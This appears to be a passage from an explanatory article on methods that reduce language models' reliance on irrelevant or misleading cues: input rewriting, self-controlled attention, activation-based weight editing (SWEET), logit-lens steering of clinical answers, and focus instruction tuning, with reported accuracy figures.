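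Weston and Sukhbaatar also tested deletion on school maths problems with one irrelevant sentence. In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many and gets 10 more, and "Max has 1000 more books than Mary". LLaMA-2-70B-chat included the books in its equation and answered that Mary has 328 pieces of candy. After the rewrite removed Max's books, it gave the right answer, 25. When the irrelevant sentence was on the same topic as the problem, deletion raised accuracy from 51.7% to 61.3%. An instruction to ignore irrelevant sentences did not help consistently.

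On the trivia questions, the team compared deletion with simpler changes:

| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, with the user's opinion | 62.8% |
| Original, with an instruction to answer in an unbiased way | 71.7% |
| Rewritten text shown together with the original | 74.5% |
| Rewritten text alone | 80.3% |

The instruction reduced the user's influence but left much of it in place. Accuracy was still 92% when the user suggested the right answer and only 38% when the user suggested a wrong one. In the third row, the misleading opinion still did harm even with a clean version next to it. This matters for paraphrasing because some methods show the model both the original and the reworded text.

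These results come from a single model released in 2023. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) builds on the same idea without rewriting the input. The model outputs which parts of the text it will attend to, and the system masks the rest. System 2 Attention selects text once, before the model answers, but this method can change the selection during generation, so a model could return to a sentence it had masked earlier. Developers can train the model with rewards for accuracy and efficient attention, so part of the method's purpose is to save computation.

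### Suppressing distraction inside the model

With access to the weights, a developer can try to change how the model responds to a distraction. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, do this without further training. Their method compares the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing a text, with and without irrelevant information:

1. Add irrelevant information to maths problems. Keep up to 20 pairs in which the model solves the original but not the altered version.
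2. Place the same written solution after both versions of a problem. Find the positions where the model's predictions differ most, and average the differences in activations there. The result is a *direction*, a pattern of change that goes with the distraction.
3. Find a second direction by comparing average activations over the whole solutions that the model writes for the two versions.
4. Measure how much each component of the model contributes to these directions. The components are neurons and attention heads, small units that each add something to the activations.
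5. Edit the weights of the main contributors so that they no longer add anything along the direction.

If $d$ is a direction of length one and $c_u$ is what component $u$ adds to the activations, its contribution is $d^\top c_u$. With $W_u$ for the component's output weights, the edit is

$$W_u' = (I - d d^\top) W_u.$$

This removes the part of the output that lies along $d$ and leaves the rest unchanged. In two dimensions, for example, if $d = (1, 0)$, a component that added $(3, 4)$ now adds $(0, 4)$. The team applied the first direction to the top quarter of contributing neurons and the second to all contributing attention heads.

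The tests covered five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights on five sets of maths problems. The next table gives average accuracy in percent and includes two methods that only reduce needless reasoning.

| Method | Original problems | Problems with irrelevant information |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 65.2 | 53.7 |
| Budget forcing | 65.3 | 62.4 |
| SEAL | 67.8 | 62.7 |
| SWEET | 67.2 | 65.5 |

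SWEET nearly closed the gap between the two kinds of problem, raising scores on the altered problems by 11.8 points. But budget forcing, which cuts the reasoning short, also raised them by 8.7 points. Much of the drop in performance may therefore have come from models repeating their reasoning after reading the extra information, rather than from using it in the solution.

Fu and colleagues looked for both problems in the written solutions. Besides shortening the reasoning, editing only the neurons reduced the share of solutions that repeated wording from the irrelevant information by 77.5%. Another model compared solutions from before and after this edit and judged that the edited model mixed in less irrelevant information in 51.6% of cases and more in 4.4%.

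Accuracy on the original problems sometimes fell. For an 8-billion-parameter model based on Llama, it dropped from 73.5% to 71.3% on one set, while accuracy on the altered versions rose from 58.1% to 64.9%.

SWEET needs examples of the kind of distraction to suppress, but the edited model then works on new problems without anyone marking the irrelevant part. Every test used maths problems with irrelevant additions. The critics' phrase in the film review is relevant, though, and suppressing the model's response to it might also make "they were wrong" harder to interpret.

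### Correcting answers from the model's layers

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) adjust individual answers without changing the model's weights. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge from discharge notes whether hospital patients had each of 16 diseases. Changing the patient's stated gender but not the clinical evidence changed the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of the notes, depending on the disease.

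A language model processes text in a series of layers, and a technique called the *logit lens* estimates which answer it favours at each one. Let the margin $m$ be the score for "yes" minus the score for "no". The method compares the margin at an early layer, where the model first seems to settle on an answer, with the margin at the last layer:

- If the two layers favour different answers, it changes nothing.
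- If they favour the same answer and the preference has grown by more than a set threshold, it pushes further towards that answer.
- If both favour "yes" but the preference has not grown enough, it pushes towards "no".
- If both favour "no" and the preference has not grown enough, it changes nothing.

The push changes the margin of the final answer to

$$m' = m + 2\alpha e,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. The value of $e$ is the early margin for a push towards the preferred answer, minus the early margin for a push against it, and zero otherwise. Suppose the early margin is 1.0, the final margin is 0.8 and $\alpha = 0.5$. The preference for "yes" has weakened, so $e = -1.0$ and the new margin is $0.8 - 1.0 = -0.2$. The answer changes to "no".

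The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and turned 1.3% of its correct answers into errors. Because the model had far more correct answers than errors, the net gain was only 201 out of roughly 17,000 answers, a little over one percentage point. Prompting did worse. Telling the model to use only clinical findings made 126 more answers wrong than it corrected. Asking for step-by-step reasoning corrected 35.7% of errors but made 47.5% of correct answers wrong.

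Fewer answers also changed with the patient's gender. The share fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, but it rose for two of the 16 diseases, from 24.4% to 27.8% for hypertriglyceridemia and from 30.2% to 33.8% for venous insufficiency.

The method doesn't require anyone to identify gender as the cue, but it seems to act mainly on errors that gender causes. It corrected 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender changed and 4.9% of those that remained. To check whether the first kind was easier to correct, Sakib and colleagues pushed every error towards the right answer by the same amount. This corrected the two kinds at nearly the same rate, 13.7% and 14.8%.

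Unlike calibration, trajectory-guided steering can correct one review and leave another alone. It could still fail on the film review. If the question is "Is this review positive?" and both layers favour "no" because of the critics' phrase, the rule either strengthens the mistake or does nothing. If the question is "Is this review negative?", the rule could push the model toward the right answer, but only if the preference for "yes" had not grown much between the layers, and a strong cue could easily make it grow. The method also requires a fixed set of answers, and all the tests used medical or biomedical text and models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

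### Training with instructions to ignore a feature

Further training can teach a model to rely on the passage or to disregard a particular cue. Some of this work extends the idea behind counterfactual demonstrations. *Context-DPO* (2024) gives a model passages with false facts and trains it to prefer answers that follow the passage over ones that follow real-world facts. *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to reward good answers on invented tasks, which include false and inconsistent passages. Neither approach requires a list of misleading phrases, but both target reliance on memorised facts.

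*Focus instruction tuning* deals with cues more directly. Lamb, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on This, Not That! Steering LLMs with Adaptive Feature Specification*, fine-tune a model on examples with an added instruction to focus on one feature, ignore one, or both. The target answer depends on the instruction. If $y$ is the correct label and $y_s$ is the label that the cue suggests, the target is

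$$y_{\text{focus}} = \begin{cases} y & \text{if the instruction is to use the real evidence or ignore the cue} \\ y_s & \text{if the instruction is to focus on the cue.} \end{cases}$$

For the film review, the target would be "positive" with the instruction "ignore the critics' opinion" and "negative" with "focus on the critics' opinion". Training also includes some examples without such an instruction, for which the target is the correct label. Training on deliberately wrong targets teaches the model to distinguish the cue from the evidence and to switch between them on request.

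The team first tested this on natural language inference, with the genre of the text as the cue. In training, genre was unrelated to the correct label. In some tests, each genre appeared with one particular label 90% of the time. Three models with 7 to 13 billion weights followed the focus instructions well. When told to ignore genre, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on genres that had not appeared in training.

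Lamb and colleagues then used BBQ, a set of questions designed to expose social stereotypes. They trained the models with instructions about six social features, such as gender, and tested them on those six and three others. Accuracy was similar on the trained and untrained features. The training data therefore need not include a cue, though the user still has to name it when asking the question. This improves on ordinary instructions, which had mixed effects in Si and colleagues' experiments.

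One of the main comparisons makes the method look better than it should. The baseline model was trained on the same examples and targets but without the focus instructions, so reviews like the one above were labelled sometimes "positive" and sometimes "negative" with no explanation, and the model could hardly learn the task well. On BBQ, the team reports that focus instruction tuning did about as well as methods designed only to remove bias. Its main advantage is that, after training, the user can still choose which feature to exclude.

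The training did not noticeably harm the models' general abilities. GPT-4o's average ratings of their responses to ordinary instructions changed by at most 0.06 on a five-point scale. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge with four options per question, Llama's accuracy fell from 30.4% to 29.6% and Mistral's from 29.4% to 29.0%. The MMLU check was weak, however, because guessing would score 25%, which left little room for either score to fall.
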